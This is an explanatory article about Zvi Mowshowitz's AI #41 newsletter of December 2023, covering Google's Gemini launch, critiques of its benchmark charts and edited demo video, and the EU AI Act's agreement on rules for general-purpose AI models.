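# AI #41 and the week of Google's Gemini launch and the EU AI Act deal (December 2023)

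## The week, the newsletter and the terms needed to follow them

AI #41 is the 7 December 2023 issue of a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence (AI) by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. It came out the day after Google announced Gemini, a rival to the AI models behind ChatGPT, and the day before negotiators in Brussels agreed on the main terms of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems. Critics almost immediately disputed Gemini's reported test scores and a video Google had released to demonstrate it. One of the hardest questions in Brussels was whether to regulate AI models themselves or only how people use them. Much of the newsletter covered an older dispute about whether people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

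### The newsletter

Mowshowitz lives in New York. He played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and worked as a trader before he turned to writing, and he runs a small policy non-profit called Balsa. In 2023 AI became the subject of much of his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. The weekly roundups also appear on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. He believes human survival is not the default outcome once machines are better than people at gaining and using power, and he reads most of the week's news with that in mind.

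Mowshowitz quotes a post, a paper or a news story and comments underneath, sometimes approvingly and sometimes rudely. AI #41 has 23 headed sections, and he advises readers who are short of time to pick the ones that interest them. Much of the quoted material comes from Twitter. When a reader on LessWrong objected that this was a poor way to find things of lasting importance, he conceded that he did too much of it, but answered that many people read him so that they don't have to follow Twitter themselves. The issue therefore covers what one well-connected circle was arguing about that week better than it covers everything else.

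Gemini gets only a few lines at the top because Mowshowitz covered it in a companion post, "Gemini 1.0" (2023), on the same day. The roundup's early sections are about the practical use of chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that adding one sentence to the start of Claude 2.1's reply raised its score on a test with very long inputs from 27% to 98%. A Twitter user had found that ChatGPT's answers to a programming question were longer on average, over five answers per prompt, when the prompt promised a tip. In leaked documents, Amazon employees warned that the company's new chatbot, Q, was inventing facts and revealing confidential data. Amazon had presented Q as the secure choice for business three days earlier.

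The policy sections mostly cover the United States. Donald Trump had promised to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI if he won the 2024 election. Senator Josh Hawley had a bill to exclude AI-generated content from Section 230, the US rule that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Opponents predicted that the bill would make the industry collapse. Mowshowitz doubted it, because nobody knew whether Section 230 covered chatbots and the companies were operating anyway. He harshly criticized the AI Alliance, a new group including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face that promoted open-source AI.

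He also criticized two economics papers on AI harms. One concluded that a socially minded developer could not limit the damage from advanced AI, because profit-seeking firms would sell the dangerous version anyway. Mowshowitz pointed out that this conclusion followed almost directly from the model's assumptions that other firms could build the dangerous version and that nobody could stop them. About the last third of the issue covers the danger of advanced AI, including a long response to an essay arguing that AI will be easy to control.

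### The situation in December 2023

The products at issue were language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. With further training, they can answer questions and follow instructions, as the models behind chatbots do.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
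| 17–22 November 2023 | OpenAI's board fires its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company takes him back |
| 6 December 2023 | Google announces Gemini |
| 7 December 2023 | Mowshowitz publishes AI #41 and "Gemini 1.0" |
| Night of 8–9 December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| 14 December 2023 | Mowshowitz publishes AI #42 |
| 8 February 2024 | Google releases the largest Gemini model |

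OpenAI, a San Francisco company backed by Microsoft's money and computers, had led the field for a year. When it released ChatGPT as a free tool in late 2022, it was already far along with GPT-4, according to a Fortune (2023) article published the same day as AI #41. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and no competitor had matched it by December. Google's chatbot, Bard, trailed, but not for every purpose. Even before Gemini, Mowshowitz had been sending his son to Bard rather than ChatGPT for help with homework.

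In November, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman without giving a clear reason, and he was back within a week. AI #41 discusses a new account by Charles Duhigg in the New Yorker. According to Duhigg, Altman had approached board members one at a time about replacing a colleague, Helen Toner, and when they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's side said he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board. Mowshowitz thought the account gave the board ample grounds for firing Altman, but wished it had explained itself from the start, at least to the key players.

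The executive order was five weeks old and was the main federal AI policy at the time. Among other things, it required companies to tell the US government when they trained exceptionally large models. Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

### What Google launched

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, announced Gemini 1.0 in *Introducing Gemini* (2023). It came in three sizes. Gemini Ultra was the largest and was meant for the hardest tasks, Gemini Pro was less capable but cheaper and faster, and Gemini Nano was small enough to run on a phone. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives the number of parameters (the internal values a model learns in training) only for Nano, which had one version with 1.8 billion and another with 3.25 billion. Google made Nano by distillation, which means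 training a small model to imitate a larger one.

Google's main selling point was that Gemini was multimodal, meaning it could take in text, images, audio and video. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that earlier multimodal systems mostly joined components that developers had trained separately. Google trained Gemini on all these kinds of data together from the beginning. A user could in principle mix them in one request, and the model could reply in text and images. It took in video as a sequence of still frames.

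The public release on 6 December was more modest. Bard began running on a version of Pro that day, but only in English and only for typed prompts (Hsiao, 2023, *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*). The upgrade reached more than 170 countries and territories, but Europe had to wait. Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of Bard, reported that Pro did better than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, on six of eight tests. Nano went into one phone, Google's Pixel 8 Pro. Software developers could build on Pro from 13 December.

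Google did not release Ultra, the model it compared with GPT-4, at launch. Pichai and Hassabis said that it still had to go through safety checks, including attempts by outside experts to make it misbehave, and promised it for early 2024. The technology newsletter Platformer called Gemini Google's "answer to GPT-4" in its launch-day report, *Google unveils Gemini*, and also said to expect the more advanced version the following year. Mowshowitz considered the staggered release Google's most important safety measure, though Google did not present it as one. He reasoned that Pro was too weak to be dangerous, and that millions of people using it would show Google what to fix before releasing Ultra.

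Google kept to its schedule. On 8 February 2024, it renamed the chatbot Gemini and opened Ultra to subscribers at $19.99 a month (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). By then Pro was available in over 40 languages and more than 230 countries and territories.

### The EU agreement and the newsletter's silence on it

EU laws of this kind usually take shape in trilogues, closed negotiations between the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (which represents the member governments) and the European Commission (which drafts the proposals). The last trilogue on the AI Act lasted 37 hours in total, according to *The European AI Act is here!*, a statement by the responsible commissioner, Thierry Breton (2023). The statement is dated Friday 8 December and refers to a deal "sealed tonight". The European Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also gives that Friday as the day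 of the agreement, but the Council's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) is dated 9 December, so accounts of the deal differ by a day.

AI #41 was already out on either date, so Mowshowitz could not have covered the deal in it. In his next issue, AI #42 of 14 December, he noted that the negotiators had reached a compromise but deliberately did not discuss it. He complained that press coverage had been terrible at telling people what was in the bill, and he preferred to wait until he could find out, even if that meant reading the whole thing himself. He was right that the text was missing, since the negotiators had made a provisional political agreement and the Council did not add the final compromise wording to its press release until 2 February 2024.

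### Terms

Developers compare models using benchmarks, standard tests with a fixed set of tasks. The most important benchmark in the Gemini launch was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including law, history, medicine and mathematics. Its creators estimated that human experts would score 89.8%. A benchmark can mislead if its questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, because the model may be reproducing memorized answers. Researchers call this contamination.

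A benchmark score also depends on how the tester puts the questions. In a 5-shot test, the prompt includes five solved examples before each question. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which often helps on problems that take several steps. Google combined chain of thought with voting in a method labeled CoT@32. The model works through each question 32 times, and if enough of the attempts agree, their shared answer counts. Otherwise, the method uses the answer the model rates most likely when it doesn't write out any reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement by testing the method on a separate set of questions. The argument over Gemini's numbers begins with the fact that the same model can score differently under 5-shot and CoT@32.

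The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that people can use for many different tasks, unlike one that only plays chess or only sorts photographs. In 2023 most people said "foundation model" instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on advanced AI, uses both terms and defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model that others can adapt to a wide range of further tasks.

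Lawmakers who wanted to single out the most powerful of these models needed something to measure, and they chose computing effort. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number of them in a training run shows how much computing went into the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text in the training data.

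The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, for instance, had 70 billion parameters and learned from about 2 trillion pieces of text, so training it took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times higher. In AI #42, Mowshowitz passed on an estimate of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, just below the threshold, and warned that the margin of error was wide. Google had trained Ultra across several data centres at once, which AI #41 mentions as a worry for anyone who hopes to supervise such training.

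Llama 2 was also the best-known example of a model with open weights. Weights are the bulk of a model's parameters, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone run the model on their own machines, study it and modify it without asking permission. Users can also train away its safeguards, at a cost Mowshowitz described as trivial, and the developer cannot take the model back. Many people call such models open source, though strictly that term requires more, such as the code and, on some definitions, the training data.

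Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend, and also the name for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so two people who both want aligned AI may want different things. AI #41 also applies the word to a person. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who saw the events at OpenAI as a small alignment problem because the board had all the formal power and still could not control Altman. Mowshowitz worries more about aligning artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, and forecasts of when it will arrive depend on the definition used.

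## Whether Google overstated Gemini: the benchmark scores and the edited video

When Google announced Gemini Ultra, almost nobody outside the company could try it, so people had to judge it from Google's benchmark scores and demonstration video. Critics attacked both within two days. They mostly accepted that the underlying results were genuine, but objected that Google's presentation made Gemini look further ahead of its rivals than it was.

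### The scores Google reported

Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Ultra had beaten the best previous results on 30 of 32 widely used benchmarks, including 10 of 12 tests of text and reasoning and all 20 tests of images, video and speech. Ultra's headline result was 90.04% on MMLU. The previous record was GPT-4's 86.4%, and no earlier model had passed the 89.8% estimate for human experts. Google credited a "new benchmark approach", CoT@32, that let the model reason about hard questions instead of relying on its first impression.

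Ultra beat the human score by about 34 of the test's 14,042 questions. Mowshowitz was sarcastic about the coincidence and suspected Google of gaming the benchmark, but his only evidence was the narrow margin.

More seriously, a chart in the announcement compared Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4%, although Ultra's score came from CoT@32 and GPT-4's from an ordinary 5-shot test. The Decoder called this misleading in *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). Google's technical report, *Gemini*, has the figures for a fairer comparison.

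| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| One direct answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 chains of thought, plain majority vote | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| CoT@32 with Google's agreement threshold | 90.04% | 87.29% | Ultra by 2.75 |

OpenAI reported the 5-shot figure for GPT-4, and Google measured the others. Ultra leads only in the last row. The report's later revision gives the same numbers.

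### How the voting rule changed the order

Google did not publish the threshold, so suppose for illustration that 60% of the attempts have to agree, which means at least 20 of the 32. On an easy question, 25 attempts end in answer B, and the rule returns B. On a harder one, 13 attempts end in B, 11 in C, 5 in A and 3 in D. A plain majority vote would return B, but 13 votes are below the threshold, so Google's rule uses the model's direct answer instead. If that answer is C and C is correct, the model gets a question right that it would have missed under majority voting.

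Ultra's scores imply that the majority vote was often wrong when the direct answer was right. The rule always returns one or the other, so the five points it gained over plain voting must come from such questions. They make up at least 5% of the test, or about 700 questions. By the same logic, written reasoning corrected a wrong direct answer on at least 6%. Google's explanation was that chains of thought can do harm when a model is clearly inconsistent. GPT-4 did not show this pattern, since voting alone raised its score to 87.3% and adding the threshold did not improve it.

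Whether this test was fair depends on whether one should compare models at their best or in ordinary use. It is reasonable to measure what a model can do by using the method that gets the best results from it, and Google used the same method on GPT-4, with a threshold tuned separately for it. But Gemini's developers had proposed this version of the method, which takes 32 attempts per question and would not be available to Bard users. Mowshowitz wondered when Google would offer it as a setting.

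If each model may use the best method anyone has found for it, Ultra's lead over GPT-4 on MMLU lasted less than a week. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) applied a modified version of Medprompt, a prompting strategy the company had developed for medical questions, to an unchanged GPT-4. The work took a couple of days, and the paper reported the highest score anyone had achieved on the complete MMLU. DailyAI noted that the margin over Ultra was 0.06 percentage points, which is about eight questions.

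Both standards are defensible, but the announcement's chart used neither. It compared Ultra's best score with GPT-4's score under ordinary conditions, which made a close contest look like a 3.6-point lead for Ultra.

### The other benchmarks and contaminated data

Google's broader claim could hold without the MMLU result, since MMLU was one of 32 tests, but Ultra's other wins over GPT-4 on text were mostly small. Where Google tested both models the same way, Ultra led by 53.2% to 52.9% on competition mathematics, by 83.6% to 83.1% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and by 74.9% to 73.9% on a new programming test. The largest gain was on HumanEval, an older programming test, where Ultra scored 74.4% against the 67.0% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Even a commentator who called the MMLU result "a bit fake" thought this gain looked like real progress. However, researchers at Carnegie Mellon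 University soon measured 76.8% for GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newer version. The researchers used their own prompts, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the scores give little reason to think Ultra was better than what OpenAI was selling at the time.

Google had a stronger case on images. On MMMU, which asks college-level questions about pictures, Ultra scored 59.4% and GPT-4's vision model 56.8%, each with one attempt per question. The technical report also claims a lead of more than five points on this test, but that lead depends on giving Ultra 32 attempts per question and taking the most common answer. Pichai and Hassabis used the single-attempt score in the announcement.

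Mowshowitz averaged the text benchmarks on which GPT-3.5 also had a score and got 61 for GPT-3.5, 79.05 for GPT-4 and 80.1 for Ultra. On a scale where GPT-3.5 is 3.5 and GPT-4 is 4, that puts Ultra at 4.03. He raised this to 4.1 because gains are harder to make near the top of a scale, but still expected GPT-4 Turbo to do best on practical work with text. Averaging unlike tests is crude, and he assumed that Google hadn't picked the benchmarks to suit its model. Still, his estimate of a slight lead at most fits the individual scores better than Google's headline did.

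Ultra also lost to GPT-4 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, scoring 87.8% to GPT-4's 95.3%. Google suspected contamination, so it trained Gemini for another hundred steps on website extracts that corresponded to HellaSwag's published training questions. Ultra then scored 96.0%, with one solved example in the prompt, and Pro rose to 89.6%. A very small amount of the right data was therefore enough to change the ranking. The experiment makes GPT-4's score look doubtful, but it can't show that OpenAI trained on such data, and Mowshowitz thought Ultra's original result was disappointing even if OpenAI had.

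Google did take some precautions against test questions leaking into its training data. It searched the data for them, withheld its results on one benchmark after finding leaks, and added tests too recent or too private to have leaked. On one of these, 150 questions from the American Mathematics Competitions of 2022 and 2023, Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 30%, a difference of about three questions.

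### What outsiders found

Pro was the first large Gemini model that outsiders could test. The Carnegie Mellon study, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023), tested Pro and its competitors on the same prompts between 11 and 22 December. On 5-shot MMLU, Pro scored 65.2%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 67.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 80.5%. Google had reported Pro ahead of GPT-3.5, by 71.8% to 70%. With chain-of-thought prompting, Pro fell further behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, scoring 62.1% to its 70.1%. The researchers left out voting over many samples because it is too expensive for many uses. Pro was slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on every English-language task in the study, but it was better at translating into the languages it supported.

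The answer format may explain part of Pro's deficit. The researchers took the first character of each reply as the answer and marked anything else wrong, and Pro chose option D far too often, which more training on multiple-choice questions might have fixed. They attributed their generally lower scores to the wording of the prompts. The study shows that a lead of one or two points on MMLU could disappear when somebody else ran the test, but it doesn't show that Google's figures were false.

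After Ultra's public release in February 2024, people could compare it directly with GPT-4. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who had used it for about a month before the release, judged it to be in GPT-4's class, though better at explaining things and worse at some hard writing and coding tasks. The analyst Chirag Dekate was more enthusiastic. He argued in Fortune (2024) that Google had leapfrogged its competitors in multimodal AI, and that YouTube's archive gave it training data they could not match. Dekate was mostly judging Google's prospects, while Mollick was reporting on daily use. Mollick's verdict roughly matches the fairer benchmark comparisons.

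### The hands-on video

The video, "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI", reached far more people than the technical report, with about a million views within a day. Pichai shared it on Twitter, saying the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. In it, a person talks, draws and moves objects around a table, and a voice responds at once, apparently to a live camera feed.

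To make the video, Google filmed the footage, gave Gemini still frames from it with typed prompts, and added the voices, so the model had not been watching or listening. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg first reported the discrepancy. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post for software developers by one of Google's creative directors, had described much of the process on launch day. Its examples show how much help the model needed.

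In one scene, a hand silently makes three gestures, and the voice says that the person is playing rock, paper, scissors. In Chen's post, Gemini first gets a picture of each gesture separately. It describes the open hand correctly, takes the fist for someone knocking on a wooden door, and reads the two extended fingers as the number two. It names the game only when it gets all three pictures at once, along with the question "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game."

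The cup trick needed more preparation. The video shows Gemini following a ball of paper under moving cups. For the post, Chen first explained that there were three cups in three positions, then showed pictures of two swaps. After each swap, he typed out which cups had moved and where the ball was, in a fixed format such as "empty, ball, empty". Gemini worked out the third swap itself and correctly reported the ball's position. Chen acknowledged that it sometimes failed, especially when someone swapped two empty cups. Akter and colleagues found a similar weakness in Pro on written puzzles. In a puzzle about three friends trading books, Pro lost track at the second of three trades.

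The map scene was the most misleading of these. The person puts down a world map and asks for an idea for a game, and Gemini seems to invent one in which it gives clues and the player points to a country. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* pointed out that Google had written the game. Chen's prompt set out the rules and included a sample round about Greenland, with one wrong guess and one right one. Gemini contributed a clue about kangaroos and koalas, and recognized from stills that a finger was on Brazil and later on Australia. That was a respectable result for 2023, but it didn't show that Gemini could devise a game.

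### Google's defense and the disclosures

Google never accepted that it had faked anything. A spokesperson told the BBC that the video showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini" and that the company had made it to show the range of the model's abilities and inspire developers. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said it illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". Five days after the launch, Sissie Hsiao, the head of Bard, called the video "completely real" and said Google had only shortened parts of it (Robison 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

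The claim about outputs seems to be largely true. The claim about prompts is weaker, as TechCrunch showed with another scene. In the video, the person asks whether drawings of the sun, Saturn and Earth are in the correct order. The prompt in Chen's post also tells Gemini to consider the distance from the sun. Vinyals later demonstrated that Gemini could answer without this hint, but only after instructions that called it an expert on planets and told it to pay attention to the order of the objects. The video showed neither the hint nor these instructions. The post also didn't explain the opening scene, in which Gemini comments on a drawing of a duck while the person is still drawing it. A Google DeepMind vice president told Bloomberg that this feature was still at the research stage.

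TechCrunch called the video fake and refused a Google spokesperson's request to change the word. Olson (2023), in *Google's Gemini Is Impressive But OpenAI Still Leads This Race*, described it as "a feat in spin". According to reports that The Decoder collected, some Google employees complained internally that the video made such results look too easy to get. The Decoder was less critical of Gemini itself. It accepted Vinyals's demonstration as evidence that the model had the underlying abilities, and noted that GPT-4 already had them.

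Mowshowitz at first doubted that Google had faked the video, but he later added a note to "Gemini 1.0" admitting that he hadn't appreciated how fake it was. His answer to whether Google had faked it became "Yes. Just yes." The video hadn't impressed him even when he believed it, because he already took most of the abilities it showed for granted. Others thought that a real system of this kind would change how people used computers.

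The remaining disagreement was whether an explanation on another page excuses a staged demonstration. Google could fairly reply that it published the explanation on the same day and linked to it from the video's description. TechCrunch conceded that nobody would have minded if the video had opened by calling itself a stylized version of the researchers' tests. But in the opening caption, Google disclosed only that it had shortened the sequences. In the description, it added that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers, but viewers had to click "more" to see this, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Google didn't mention stills or typed prompts in either place, so a careful viewer who read both notices would have wrongly concluded that the conversation was real but slower. The separate post therefore doesn't excuse the video, though it is evidence against the idea that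 Google was trying to keep the method secret.

Mowshowitz treats honesty about capabilities and benchmarks as an important sign of a laboratory's commitment to safety, and he saw worrying signs that Google DeepMind was willing to twist the facts. Gemini's safety precautions concerned him much less, since he didn't think the model was dangerous. His argument about honesty has some force, because outsiders often depend on a developer's own account of what an unreleased model can do. But the launch is mixed evidence about Google's honesty. The technical report included the unfavorable 5-shot score, the effect of the threshold and the HellaSwag experiment, and the critics took much of their case from it. The exaggeration was in the material for the general public, which Google's most senior people promoted.

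In 2024 the National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog within a US industry body, asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. Google agreed to unlist the video on YouTube so that it no longer appears in searches, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). People can still watch it alongside the post that explains how Google made it. The division did not rule on whether the video was misleading. Kelley Drye reported that the division was satisfied with the video as long as the explanation was next to it, which suggests that the placement of the disclosure was what mattered.

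Google later built roughly what the video had depicted. In December 2024, it gave developers a tool for live conversation with Gemini by voice and video, and in the spring of 2025 it brought the camera feature to phone users. In November 2026, the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newly released Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

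## Whether to regulate AI models or only their uses: the EU agreement

While Google was presenting Gemini, EU negotiators were deciding whether the AI Act should impose legal duties on models like it or only on the products companies build with them. Disagreement over this question nearly caused the Act to fail in November 2023. The day after AI #41 appeared, the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

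### How the negotiations stalled

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by purpose. It would impose no duties on spam filters and many on software that ranks job applicants, and it would ban a few uses. Most of the duties would fall on the company that put a system on the market for a particular purpose.

ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because the model behind it had no particular purpose. A small firm that built a recruiting tool on GPT-4 would have to show that the tool was accurate and the data behind it were sound, although OpenAI had chosen the training data and kept it secret. *EU policymakers* (2023), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, warned that the law could burden smaller European companies instead of the technology giants.

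In June 2023 Parliament approved its version of the law, which added duties for foundation models. Over 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, replied with an open letter predicting that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw from European AI (Fortune, 2023). That autumn Spain, which was chairing the Council, suggested stricter rules for "high-impact" models, according to Agence Europe.

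On 9 November, at a meeting of a Council working group, Germany, France and Italy turned against any rules for foundation models. According to Tech Policy Press, Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the law a 0% to 10% chance. In GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*, the political analyst Nick Reiners said the three countries could form a blocking minority, though the Council's rules require four states for that. The three had almost half the EU's population, so they needed only one ally. A long delay could have been fatal to the law because a European election was due in June 2024.

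### The case for regulating uses

Italy, France and Germany argued in a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. The same model can write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French start-up Mistral, quoted in Willison (2023), compared AI models to the programming language C. He argued that although people can write malware in C, governments ban the malware and strengthen the networks instead of regulating the language.

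Critics also objected to writing untested rules into law. CEPS noted that the Commission's original impact assessment had not considered the new provisions on models, and that nobody could gather proper evidence in the middle of a trilogue. Its commentator preferred to let a new AI Office write rules later and to warn companies that legislation would follow if problems persisted.

The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation", which was stricter than a voluntary code. Every developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's abilities, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards, and companies could report developers who broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first, but after an observation period, developers who repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem could face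 penalties.

National interest probably explains the timing. Fortune (2023) pointed to Germany's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha, a start-up backed by SAP and Bosch, and to Cédric O, a former French minister who cofounded Mistral and was its chief lobbyist. But the argument could still be right even if it was self-interested, so critics had to answer it on its merits.

The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 smaller companies, agreed with the governments that the law should focus on applications. But it noted that most of the businesses affected would be small firms using somebody else's model, and that without good documentation they would face legal risks they could not manage. It therefore supported a defined list of minimum duties for model developers.

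### The case for binding duties on models

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, answered the three governments in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It responded to comparisons like Mensch's by arguing that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or spreading a pathogen. It also pointed out that OpenAI charged for access to its models, so they were already products.

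The institute's best argument was that only a model's developer can fix some faults. A recruiting firm can check its tool's answers, but it cannot remove a bias from training data it has never seen. A flaw in one model also passes into every application that uses it, so it makes sense to look for the flaw once, at the source.

The institute distrusted codes of conduct because companies can leave them. X, formerly Twitter, had withdrawn from the EU's code on disinformation, and the Commission could not stop it. The institute also objected that model cards dated from 2019 and relied on developers' own assessments. These objections applied better to an ordinary voluntary code than to the governments' plan, which made the cards compulsory and left penalties possible later. The institute overstated its case by saying the plan exempted foundation models entirely. Both sides wanted developers to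 document their models, but they disagreed about whether the law should also require safety testing and whether penalties should apply from the start.

### What the negotiators agreed

Announcements by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission set out the main terms. The Commission's statement is titled *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

| What the rules cover | Examples or condition | Main consequence | Maximum fine |
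|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring, scraping faces from the internet, emotion recognition at work or school | Illegal | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk uses | Recruitment, medical devices, border control, water and power supply | Risk controls, good data, activity logs, human oversight | €15 million or 3% |
| Chatbots and synthetic media | Deepfakes | Users must know they are dealing with AI | €15 million or 3% |
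| All general-purpose models | Any size | Technical documentation, compliance with copyright law, a summary of the training content | €15 million or 3% |
| Models with "systemic risk" | The most capable | All of the above for models, plus evaluations, attempts to make the model misbehave, incident reports and cybersecurity | €15 million or 3% |

The higher of the two amounts applies, and small companies have lower caps. National authorities supervise most uses. The new AI Office in the Commission supervises models, with advice from a panel of independent scientists.

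Parliament won the binding duties and the separate tier for powerful models, which the three governments had explicitly opposed. The governments also got some of what they wanted, since the Commission planned to work out the details of the heavier duties in codes of practice drafted with industry, scientists and civil society.

Developers of open-weight models got a partial exemption, although Spain had proposed in November to drop it. Under the final 2024 law, a developer that releases a model under a free and open licence, with its weights and information about its design, does not have to prepare the technical documentation. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, which nobody can work out from the weights. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. This limit is sensible because releasing weights is irreversible.

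### Complaints from rights groups and industry

Digital rights groups were more concerned about police use of AI than about foundation models. The deal allows police to use live facial recognition in public places, with a judge's prior approval, to search for victims of certain crimes, prevent a terrorist threat or find people suspected of listed serious crimes. Mher Hakobyan, an adviser at Amnesty International, argued in the organization's *EU* that no safeguards could prevent the harm and that only the complete ban Parliament had first wanted would be enough. He also objected that European companies could still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

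In *EU AI Act* (2023), the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) found further gaps in the agreement. The ban on emotion recognition leaves out policing and migration, where the group thought it most harmful, and developers have wide discretion to decide that their own systems are not high-risk. EDRi's claim that the EU had taken steps to legalize live facial recognition is only half right, because the final law lets police use it only where a national law permits it, and countries may set stricter limits. But the group was right to expect problems in the drafting. According to La Quadrature du Net's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, negotiators then severely weakened the limits on searching recorded footage during talks that were supposed to be technical.

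Some industry groups thought the law did too much. Meyer (2023) collected industry reactions in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, predicted an exodus of European AI companies. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation wanted legislators to wait until they understood what they were regulating. But Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum, which represents local AI entrepreneurs, expected the law's provisions for small companies to strengthen them.

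### Is computing effort a fair proxy for danger?

None of the three announcements gave the threshold for the upper tier, which was 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29* listed only GPT-4 and Gemini as above it at the time.

The estimate for Gemini Ultra that Mowshowitz passed on, 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is nine times the EU line and 0.9 times the American reporting line. The estimate has a wide margin of error. It would have to be nine times too high for Ultra to fall to the EU line, but if the true figure were about 11% higher, Ultra would reach the American one. Later outside estimates have ranged from about 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, so Ultra is clearly in the EU's upper tier, but whether it reached the American line is uncertain. Llama 2 was at about a twelfth of the EU line.

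Computing effort is a useful criterion because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. It also tends to rise with ability, and few small companies can afford much of it. But six technology associations complained in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that the proposed criteria had no clear link to the risk of what people would build. The final law partly meets this objection by making the threshold a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold or add a smaller model on other grounds, such as the number of users.

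The deal faced an early test two days later, when Mistral released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B, a small model that rivalled GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) presented Mixtral as exposing gaps in the law. Mixtral did show that models of a given ability were getting cheaper. But few people considered GPT-3.5 a danger to society, so a small model of similar ability is weak evidence that the threshold was too high.

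A deeper weakness is that the threshold counts only computing used in training, so it does not account for gains that users get by letting a model work for longer. Gemini Ultra, for example, gained six points on MMLU when Google let it make 32 attempts at each question.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the figure. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimated 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B from the model's 340 billion parameters and the amount of training data, which the usual formula implies was about 9 trillion tokens. But Epoch inferred Gemini 1.5 Pro's training compute from benchmark scores, and it placed GPT-4.1 above the threshold partly because the model performed better than GPT-4.5. Estimates based on performance can't be used to test whether compute predicts ability, because they are based on the assumption that it does.

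The upper tier also now includes more models. Epoch's list has xAI's Grok-2 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra as well as newer OpenAI models. In a separate projection, Epoch AI expected that by 2030, tens to hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are well behind the best.

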